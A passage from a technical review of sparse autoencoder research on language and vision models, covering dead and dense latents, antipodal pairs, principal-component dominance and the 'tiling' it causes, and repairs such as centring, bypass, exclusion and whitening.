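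- AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, adds a loss for how well the dead latents reconstruct the error that the others leave.
- Ghost gradients also train dead latents through a reconstruction made from them alone.
- Resampling gives dead latents new starting weights, aimed at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

AuxK applies a ReLU first, so it gives no training signal to latents with negative pre-activations. It still reduces their number indirectly, by keeping alive many latents that would otherwise drop below zero and die when the winning latents shrink. This helps at γ between 10 and 20, but at 30 or more, most of the negative latents were dead from the beginning. Ghost gradients did not fix deaths caused by an offset either.

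### Subtracting the mean

If the offset causes latents to die, removing it should prevent this. Simon and colleagues tested this by starting b at a typical activation, which has the same effect as subtracting that activation from every token. This reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. After full training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without a remedy, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

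The rescued latents were useful. The researchers tested how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could identify well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192. So for this model, the missing latents had made the activations seem to represent fewer concepts than they did.

Subtracting the mean can increase the number of dead latents when a few tokens have extreme activations. In ModernBERT-Large, subtracting the mean at layer 20 raised the share of latents that were dead before training from 35% to 88%. A few very large activations had pulled the mean away from the typical token, so subtracting it gave ordinary tokens a new offset. When Simon and colleagues instead subtracted the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, no latents were dead. For layers with massive activations,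 researchers should therefore centre on the geometric median or leave those tokens out of the mean.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that centring did not eliminate dead latents in Evo1, a model of DNA. The conference's lay summary of the paper wrongly claims that it did so in every model tested. In Evo1, centring reduced the share of dead latents before training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the model's 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of its variance. Latents that point partly along those four directions are in the top k on nearly every token, so the rest almost never fire.

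### Activations that use few directions

In language models, the evidence linking low effective rank to dead latents comes mainly from attention outputs. Wang and colleagues examined Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Dead latents were most common at the attention outputs and at the MLP outputs of the last two layers. These SAEs all have 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, so different settings can't explain the contrast between layers.

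Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs with several widths and L0 values. The table gives the share of dead latents at a width of 32,768.

| Activation | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 8, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Block 8, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Block 16, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
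| Block 16, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Block 24, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Block 24, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attention output has more dead latents than the residual stream in every comparison, but effective rank can't fully explain the dead latents. At L0 = 32, 45.7% of the residual stream's latents are dead at block 16 and 0.3% at block 24, although the effective ranks are almost the same. The SAE's settings also matter. Doubling the width raises the residual stream's share at block 16 to 61%, and quadrupling L0 cuts the attention output's share at the same block from 79.9% to 25.6%. Readers therefore can't infer much about the model from a plot with many dead latents unless they know the SAE's width and L0.

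Wang and colleagues introduced Active Subspace Initialisation to test whether the starting directions caused the dead latents. They projected the SAE's random starting directions onto the 768 directions, out of 4,096, along which the attention output varies most, so that each latent began in a part of the space that the activations occupy. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, the average number of dead latents at block 16 fell from 16,144 to 4. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer dimensions.

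The best-known result is for an SAE with about a million latents, where the share of dead latents dropped from 87% to below 1%. To achieve this, Wang and colleagues combined the new starting directions with SparseAdam, a variant of the usual training algorithm, Adam. At that size, the new starting directions alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. Adam keeps a running average of past updates for every weight. If a latent stays inactive for a long time, this average becomes outdated, and when the latent fires again, the next update can be large enough to silence it. SparseAdam updates the average only when the latent is active.

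Reviving dead latents improved the reconstruction only slightly. In the experiment with 32,768 latents, half had been dead, but reviving thousands of them reduced the normalised error only from 0.334 to 0.317, or about 5%. A blinded check of sampled latents found no significant difference in how consistent their meanings were.

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between low rank and dead latents but say its cause is unresolved. The mechanism in Evo1 may not apply to Llama. Simon and colleagues found that centring left many dead latents only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions, while Wang and colleagues report about 60% for attention outputs. Simon and colleagues calculate effective rank from squared spreads and Wang and colleagues from unsquared ones, but the gap is large. Evo1's latents were also dead before training, whereas the Llama figures are for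 trained SAEs.

Training can also kill latents that are active at the start. Simon and colleagues found that a very high learning rate or a strong L1 penalty could do this. In one centred SAE that began with no dead latents, the strongest L1 penalty they tried killed about 80% of its latents.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

The offset that silences some latents can also produce dense ones. Latents whose encoder directions point along μ start out positive on every token, and the SAE can use them to reconstruct μ while b is still moving towards it. Consistent with this, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a group of very dense latents whose decoder directions closely match the SAE's constant offset. Retraining those SAEs on centred activations would show whether these latents are only a substitute for the offset.

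But this can't explain most dense latents, because many of them carry information that changes from token to token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies them mainly in Gemma 2 2B, using published JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. Before interpreting them, the researchers asked whether dense latents are a product of SAE training or reflect structure in the activations.

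They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of the model, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as before. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove the dense latents, whose number stabilised within about 100,000 steps.

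The experiment shows that this kind of SAE does not produce dense latents from all data. It does not show that every dense latent is meaningful, because removing a strong signal would eliminate both the latents that represent it well and those that represent it badly. It also covers only the final layer, which differs from other layers in how many dense latents it has and what they do.

### Two latents for one direction

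Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are nearly opposite. A latent's activation can't be negative, so if a quantity in the model varies between −3 and +3, an SAE needs one latent for the positive values and another for the negative ones. When both signs are equally common and the threshold is low, each latent fires on almost half of all tokens.

To find such pairs, the researchers gave each latent i the score

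s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)]

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked for these and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same pattern appeared at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 11 of GPT-2, and with both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

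In a plot, an antipodal pair of latents can look like two separate properties that happen to exclude each other, when they may be the two ends of one scale. In that case, the scale is in the activations and the SAE splits it at zero. A researcher can undo the split by subtracting one latent's activation from the other's and plotting the difference as a single signed value.

### Why density rises before the output

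The share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and increases in the last two layers. The subspace they span also changes, as measured by the angles between different layers' subspaces, which are near 0° when the subspaces overlap and near 90° when they are unrelated. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ sharply from both. The increase in the last two layers therefore does not come from the same dense latents firing more often.

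The dense latents also have different functions at different depths. Before layer 10, some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Some in the early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In the middle layers, some stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow the current topic. In the last layers, many relate to the next token.

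Alphabet latents are the clearest example. Each one raises or lowers the scores of many next tokens that start with the same letter. A latent qualifies if at least 90% of the 100 vocabulary tokens its decoder direction raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most, have the same first character. Layer 25 has 114 such latents, and 21 of them are dense, making up about 20% of the layer's dense latents.

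Alphabet latents promote next tokens that start with particular letters, whereas the latents in the absorption experiments responded to the first letter of the current word. One alphabet latent promotes tokens that start with R and fires on 16% of tokens. Others are much more specific, such as a latent for tokens that start with "br", which fires on only 0.6%. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer. If a late-layer plot shows the same few latents on many unrelated words, some of them may reflect similar next-token predictions rather than similarities between the words themselves.

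### Latents that change the model's confidence

Another group of dense latents in the final layer has almost no direct effect on which token comes next. The unembedding amplifies some directions of the residual stream and nearly removes others. The researchers called a latent nullspace-aligned if more than 20% of its encoder vector's length was in the ten directions that the unembedding amplifies least. About 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 met this condition, but they made up 40% of the dense latents.

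A large value along an ignored direction can still affect the output, because the final normalisation then shrinks everything else. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, giving probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the large value doubles the activation's length, the normalisation halves both scores and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still the more likely, but the entropy, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

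To test whether the model uses this mechanism, the researchers replaced the activation's value along a latent's decoder direction with a constant, for nullspace-aligned latents and for 50 random latents, and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Several nullspace-aligned latents had a much larger effect than the random ones. The one with the largest effect belonged to an antipodal pair whose activation closely followed the model's entropy, and removing that pair's direction lowered entropy.

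They then repeated the test with the normalisation frozen, so that the activation was rescaled by the same factor as before the change. The effect on entropy became much smaller. Freezing the normalisation would have made little difference if the direction had worked mainly by changing token scores directly, so the test is good evidence that the model uses this direction to regulate its confidence. Other nullspace-aligned latents had hardly any effect on entropy, so being nullspace-aligned is not an explanation in itself.

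### Is each dense latent a unit the model uses?

Some researchers regard dense latents as a defect because they are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and because SAEs are meant to find sparse components. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* cites work by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) on removing high-frequency latents from JumpReLU SAEs as an example of adding a penalty to the loss. Rajamanoharan co-wrote both papers, so the two views do not belong to entirely separate groups of researchers.

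Reducing the number of dense latents with a penalty doesn't establish whether they reflected model structure or were artefacts of sparse coding. The dense signal is still in the activations, so the SAE must either divide it among sparser latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. The penalty could therefore make the latents easier to read but give a worse account of how the model works. It could also remove latents that were artefacts.

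Evidence for a dense subspace also establishes less than evidence for the individual latents in it, because different sets of latents can span the same subspace. If a model stores two quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions, an SAE could learn one latent for each quantity, or one for (a + b)/√2 and one for (a − b)/√2. When a = 3 and b = 1, the first pair of latents has values 3 and 1, and the second has values 2.83 and 1.41. Both pairs reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents.

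Sparse features usually break this tie. If b is zero, the first version needs one active latent and the second still needs two, so a sparsity rule favours the first. With dense features, both quantities are present on most tokens, so the tie remains. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* acknowledges that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. The latents that track sentences and paragraphs may be an example, since many correlate with both and could be mixtures.

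Experiments that change the model can provide stronger evidence for a particular direction, as the entropy test does for one antipodal pair. For the topic-like latents in the middle layers, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like earlier passages in that text that had activated the first latent or those that had activated the second. For several pairs, the continuation usually shifted towards the chosen latent's passages. The judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases, but this rose to 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts.

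The researchers suggest that these directions track whichever topic is active, rather than a fixed topic. They can't rule out that each direction instead represents one very abstract property that nobody has managed to describe.

The categories in "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" cover less than half of the dense latents studied. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features, and they know of no reliable way to tell these from truly dense ones. The interpretations also come mostly from one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim well for a few latents and for the dense subspace of the final layer, but not for dense latents in general.

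### Rare latents that share a direction

The latents that Bricken and colleagues found to fire very rarely raise the same problem. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) gives the full results of the replication described earlier. The researcher trained an L1 SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a single-block language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these, 97.5% had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average.

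A second SAE with a different random start produced another rare cluster, and the average directions of the two clusters had a cosine of 0.96. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the match. But removing the whole cluster had very little effect. The share of the model's prediction loss that the SAE recovered fell from 92% to 91%. The texts that activated the latents most strongly had no obvious pattern, and the shared direction had no apparent connection to unusually long activations. It also had no apparent connection to the average activation, which makes γ an unlikely explanation too.

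A reader of the replication proposed that the latents were slowly dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible, and training can achieve this by turning the latent's encoder direction until nearly all activations lie on its negative side. Many latents would converge on the direction that best minimizes firing, as would those in a second SAE trained on the same activations. Nothing would push their decoder directions to align, which fits the observation that these were all different. If the training procedure ruled out the best encoder direction, the latents would move to the next best one, as the researcher had seen after forcing the SAE to be orthogonal to the shared direction.

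On this account, the direction recurs across random starts because the activations leave one side of it almost empty. That is a real property of the activations, but the model need not use the direction for anything. The orthogonality test can't rule this out because it restricted the SAE and left the activations unchanged, unlike the dense-latent experiment, which changed the activations.

The researcher found the argument persuasive, but some of the evidence does not fit. Latents pushed towards silence should have strongly negative encoder offsets, but the reader who proposed the idea did not find unusually negative ones in this SAE. These latents should also fire less and less often, but after about 1.6 billion training tokens many of them began to fire more often, from below one token in 100,000 to as much as one in 10,000. This trend is hard to interpret because the rarest latents were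 regularly resampled. The reader suggested not resampling a random subset of them and checking whether their firing rates keep falling or level off.

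## What happens when one direction holds most of the variance?

If activations vary mostly along one direction, an SAE can rebuild that direction in many equally good ways, and its reconstruction score depends mostly on how well it does so. Delisle and Tan trace both problems to massive activations, which give the first principal component between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they examined. Both problems have largely disappeared by the final block of Pythia-1.4B. Their paper is a recent preprint and seems to have no published reply or independent replication yet.

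Subtracting the mean does not help here because PC1 is a direction of variation around the mean, and Delisle and Tan calculate it after centring. Subtracting the mean did revive most of the dead latents in several models that Simon and colleagues studied.

### How several latents can rebuild PC1

Take a centred activation that consists of a signal of size s along PC1 and nothing else. Suppose the SAE has two latents whose decoder directions have length one and a squared alignment with PC1 of 0.1, which means that the square of their cosine with PC1 is 0.1. They lean away from PC1 in opposite directions. If v is PC1 and u is a direction at right angles to it, the two decoder directions are

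d₁ = 0.316v + 0.949u

d₂ = 0.316v − 0.949u

When both latents fire at 1.58s, their u parts cancel and their v parts add up to 2 × 1.58s × 0.316 = s. The reconstruction is exact, even though neither latent points mainly along PC1. The two activations sum to 3.16s, whereas a single latent along PC1 would give the same reconstruction with an activation of s.

Removing one of the two latents leaves half the signal along PC1 and an error of 1.5s along u, a direction in which the token had no signal. The total squared error is 0.25s² + 2.25s² = 2.5s², whereas removing both latents would leave a total of only s². A latent can therefore seem vital when tested alone, because removing it breaks a cancellation. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents "tiles".

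A TopK SAE limits how many latents fire but does not penalize how strongly they fire. With k = 64, either one aligned latent or two tiles can represent the signal within that limit and with zero error. A second training run could use another perpendicular direction in place of u, and its tiles would have a cosine of only 0.1 with those of the first run. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist for an isolated signal along one direction if k is at least 2.

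An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it penalizes the sum of the activations. Reconstructing the signal from unit-length directions requires a sum of at least s, and only latents exactly along PC1 reach that minimum.

Real activations contain more than PC1, so the proof covers an idealised case. Delisle and Tan also retrained only the latents most aligned with PC1, using 40 random restarts across eight models. None of the restarts came within 1% of the original group's error after the same number of training steps. The alternatives in a finished SAE may therefore not be equally good, or they may be hard to find by training.

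### The most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle block of ten language models, usually from five random starts. Each SAE had k = 64 and four latents per activation dimension. The training data were five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in pieces of at most 128 tokens. To rank the latents, they set each one to zero and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. A latent counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run.

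Some disagreement between runs is normal. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that only 30% of the latents in one large SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. Surprisingly, the 50 most important latents are often shared much less than the dictionary as a whole. The table gives sharing rates for nine of the models, and its last two columns show the effect of two repairs described below.

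| Model | PC1 share | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, bypass | Top 50, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49% | 13% | 83% | 87% |
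| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 92% |

In the five worst cases, 4% to 13% of the top 50 recur, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. (The paper's introduction gives 5% to 11% for the same five models.) Llama-3.1-70B, with only two runs, has rates of 38% for the top 50 and 56% overall.

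The fault affects only the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 latents recur, compared with 60% of the top 300. Across each whole dictionary, more important latents recur slightly more often, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

This helps reconcile the result with an apparently opposite one from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and removed randomly chosen latents. Removing stable latents harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Tiles are about 1% of a dictionary, so a small random sample contains few of them, while a top-50 list may consist almost entirely of tiles. This explanation is weaker for the largest samples they removed, which should have included some tiles.

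### Evidence that the tiles cancel

Alignment with PC1 predicts which latents recur. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has an average squared alignment of about 0.001. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate for their dictionary. Tiles form a continuous range above that threshold (or above 0.03 in seven of the models), and at most 2.6% of them recur. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but half the dictionaries have no such latents.

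Delisle and Tan tested whether tiles matter because of broken cancellation by splitting each top-50 latent's contribution to the reconstruction into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part did between 71% and 107% as much damage as removing the whole latent, depending on the model. In GPT-2, removing only the PC1 part did about 1% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

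They also added up the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts and divided the total by the squared length of the parts' sum. This ratio is about 1 when the parts are unrelated and large when they cancel. Random groups of latents had ratios between 0.89 and 0.99, while the groups most aligned with PC1 had ratios from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Part of the result depends on setting latents to zero, which is a harsh test. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values from the same latent and left its zeros alone, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without a repair. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred without a repair, and bypass raised this to 95.5%. So tiling can distort an importance ranking even under a gentler test, but it doesn't do so in every model.

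Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception to the main pattern. Delisle and Tan explain that its tiles receive a smaller share of the total importance because they fire almost exclusively on the first token. This can't be the whole explanation, because PC1's dominance in GPT-2 also comes from the first position, and GPT-2 is among the worst affected. Leaving that position out of the loss used for ranking raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

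### Charging latents for their size

If tiling persists because TopK does not penalize activation size, adding such a penalty should reduce the tiling. Delisle and Tan added β times the summed latent activation to the TopK loss and retrained five GPT-2 SAEs at each of four settings.

| β | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.1389 |
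| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.1387 |

Sharing rose fifteenfold while sparsity and reconstruction stayed within 1%, which is strong evidence that the missing penalty on size causes the instability. The number of latents with alignments between 0.01 and 0.3 increased from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the two-latent example would suggest that the SAE settles on one aligned latent. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but they now recurred in 72% of cases instead of 3%. Their perpendicular parts also agreed between runs, so the penalty seems to select one way of splitting PC1 among many latents.

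The penalty weight β needs tuning. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 raised sharing from 10% to 94% with no downside, but β = 10 reduced L0 to about 8 and more than doubled the content error. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with a slightly different training procedure, β = 0.3 left nearly the whole dictionary inactive, with an L0 of 0.05, which Delisle and Tan do not explain.

Another way to discourage tiling is to start one latent along PC1 and then train normally. In GPT-2 this cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised sharing to 68%, but the content error grew by about 11%. Changing the dictionary's width barely changed the number of tiles (about 65 at half the width and 64 at double), so a sweep over width would have made the tiles look like a stable property of the model.

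Results with other sparsity rules give further support. A Gated SAE, which does not appear in the earlier comparisons, computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and its penalty applies only to whether the latent fires. For the JumpReLU SAEs in this experiment, the researchers recalibrated the thresholds from the data instead of learning them. The top-50 sharing rates in the table differ somewhat from those above because Delisle and Tan ranked only 1,500 strongly active latents per SAE.

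| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

Only the L1 SAEs, which penalise activation size directly, are reliable in every model. The Gated results vary widely, but a more specific test on GPT-2 fits the explanation. Adding a size penalty that acted only on the parameters for firing strength raised sharing from 11% to 89%. When the same penalty acted only through the shared encoder, sharing stayed low, at 10%. The drawback of L1 SAEs is that they also shrink the activation of every active latent.

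### The dominance factor

PC1 also distorts the reconstruction score. Let w₁ be its share of the total variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up. Dividing each part by the variance available to it gives

FVU = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

Content FVU is the error on everything outside PC1, whether or not that part has any readable meaning. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, leaving

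FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − w₁) the dominance factor. At w₁ = 0.97, it is about 33. An SAE with an FVU of 0.005, which explains 99.5% of the variance, would then miss about 17% of the content. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 97% of the variance.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, which gives a factor of about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the content. For the standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan measured, the approximation is accurate to within 0.2%. The factor depends only on the activations, so a researcher can calculate it before training an SAE.

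### Bypass, exclusion and whitening

Bypass removes PC1 from what the SAE has to reconstruct. The researcher finds PC1 from centred training activations, subtracts each activation's component along it, and trains the SAE on the remainder. When the reconstruction goes back into the language model, the researcher adds back the PC1 component and the mean. This step is essential because replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

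In Pythia-160M, removing the first principal component (PC1) increased the proportion of top-50 latents that recurred, from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 50 directions gave rates between 74% and 90%, so removing one is enough. Bypassing PC1 had a similar effect in crosscoders, which are dictionaries that represent two sets of activations at once, where recurrence among the top 50 latents rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

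Reconstruction improved substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where content error fell by 34% and splice cost by 44%. In the other models, content error fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and splice cost by 0.6% to 10.6%. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate, 99% of the improvement in content error remained in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained in three other models.

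The latents that bypass ranks highest are often easier to describe. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used it to judge which texts activate the latent. The score is the chance that the second model rates an activating text above a non-activating one. In Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.55, close to guessing, to 0.73. Scores improved in the five worst affected models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Llama's score may have fallen because latents that fire only on the first token are easy to describe.

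Bypassing PC1 has less effect on the dictionary as a whole. The overall sharing rate stayed between 44% and 68%, and text classifiers built on 20 latents gained or lost less than one percentage point on average. The bypass also leaves PC1 uninterpreted, so researchers would have to study that direction separately to learn what it does.

Post-hoc exclusion takes less work because it leaves the SAE unchanged. When ranking latents, the researcher skips those with a squared alignment of 0.01 or more, which make up 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents. The new top 50 recur about as often as under bypass. Their individual effects are much smaller, raising GPT-2's loss by an average of 0.013 instead of 0.097, but this is expected if the larger effects came from broken cancellation. Exclusion does not free the places that tiles occupy on tokens with massive activations, and it does not improve the reconstruction.

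The new rankings also gave better latents for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After exclusion, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. These rates are low. In Gemma-2-2B, which had no tiling problem in its top 50, the edits succeeded about 64% of the time with or without exclusion.

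Whitening reduces PC1 instead of removing it. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their dimensions vary together, the standard transformation is

z = C^(−1/2) x

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) argue in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that this prevents a bias towards high-variance directions and makes training more stable. Delisle and Tan used a softened version that adds a constant, one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, to every direction's variance before rescaling. In Qwen-2.5-7B this constant is roughly 300 times the average variance outside PC1, so the transformation mainly shrinks the few strongest directions and leaves the variances of the others far from equal.

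With the same number of stored values, whitening cut Qwen's content error by 39% and bypass cut it by 38%. But whitening raised total error to 2.4 times its original value. Training on rescaled activations gives errors along PC1 less weight, and reversing the transformation makes them large again. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening slightly increased even the content error. In GPT-2, it reduced content error by less than 2% and made the model's predictions slightly worse.

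### How normalisation changes the ratio

Delisle and Tan applied the same calculation to dictionaries released by other groups, dividing content FVU by total FVU. A ratio of 1 means that total FVU does not understate the content error. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2). It was 1.49 for a Pythia SAE, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 (which covers Gemma 3) and 98.8 for Qwen Scope (SAEs for Qwen models).

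Much of this range comes from preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, so a token with massive values gets no more weight than any other. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals. A low ratio may therefore reflect the scale used to calculate it rather than the model's activations.

Qwen Scope left extremely long activations out of the training data but did not publish the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan excluded activations more than five times the median length, about 0.8% of tokens, the ratios at the early and middle layers fell to about 1.03. With all tokens included, the SAEs at the early layer had a total FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting the mean. The extreme ratios thus partly reflect tokens that these SAEs never learned to reconstruct.

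Leaving long tokens out of training can make an SAE perform worse if it must later process complete texts. Delisle and Tan tried this with their own GPT-2 SAEs, using a cutoff of ten times the median length. It slightly lowered the content error on ordinary tokens. But inserting reconstructions of all tokens raised the model's loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained on everything.

Leaving out the first token does not always remove PC1's dominance, either. PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token works only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, PC1 still held 91% after Delisle and Tan left out the first token.

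### The fault fades near the output

For late-layer plots, the most relevant experiment is the one that compares three depths of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 24 blocks numbered from 0.

| Layer | PC1 share | Top 50 | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 | 11% | 96% | 92% |

At the final block, the dominance factor is also only about 1.1, so neither tiling nor a misleading score is much of a concern there. The experiment used only two runs per layer, so the drop from 96% to 92% under bypass is just two latents out of 50, but the contrast between layers is far too large for that to matter.

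The result fits the earlier finding that models cancel their massive values shortly before the output, but PC1's share of the variance does not always keep falling through the final block. In Pythia-160M, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, it peaks at 93% around layer 4, falls to 78% at layer 9 and 45% at layer 10, then rises to 64% at the last block. The final normalisation reduces it to 6%. A plot of that last block could therefore look very different depending on whether the researcher took activations before or after normalisation.

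Released dictionaries suggest the same decline in other models. The table gives the ratio of content FVU to total FVU at three depths, with no extra filtering of long tokens in Qwen.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 175–220 | 92–105 | 4.0 |

The late layer in Qwen3-8B is layer 30 of 36, where PC1 still holds 75% of the variance and total FVU understates the content error fourfold. A layer in the last third of a model can therefore still have this problem, though much more mildly than the middle layers do.

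Text length matters too. Most of Delisle and Tan's results come from passages of at most 128 tokens, in which a first token with a long activation vector has unusual weight. They varied the text length for a released Pythia-160M SAE at layer 6.

| Tokens per text | PC1 share | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 8.1 |
| 512 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 1.5 |

Each time the text length quadruples, the variance along PC1 falls by a factor of about four relative to the rest. We would expect this if each text has a few massive tokens regardless of its length. The middle-layer figures for short Wikipedia passages may therefore overstate the problem for SAEs used on long documents, at least in models where most of the massive tokens come at the start.

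### Removing the dominance from a vision model

All the repairs so far change the SAE or its input. Vision transformers allow a test that changes the model instead and keeps the SAE's training the same. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some produce very large activations at unimportant background patches and use those patches to store intermediate results. Register tokens are extra tokens that give the model a separate place to store these results.

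Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on the patch activations, but not the register activations, of DINOv2-base, a vision model. They compared the original model with a version trained with registers. They also added a register to the original model without retraining it, and redirected the output of either two or 50 neurons to that register.

| Version | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
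| Original | 96% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Register added, 2 neurons | 76% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added, 50 neurons | 4% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

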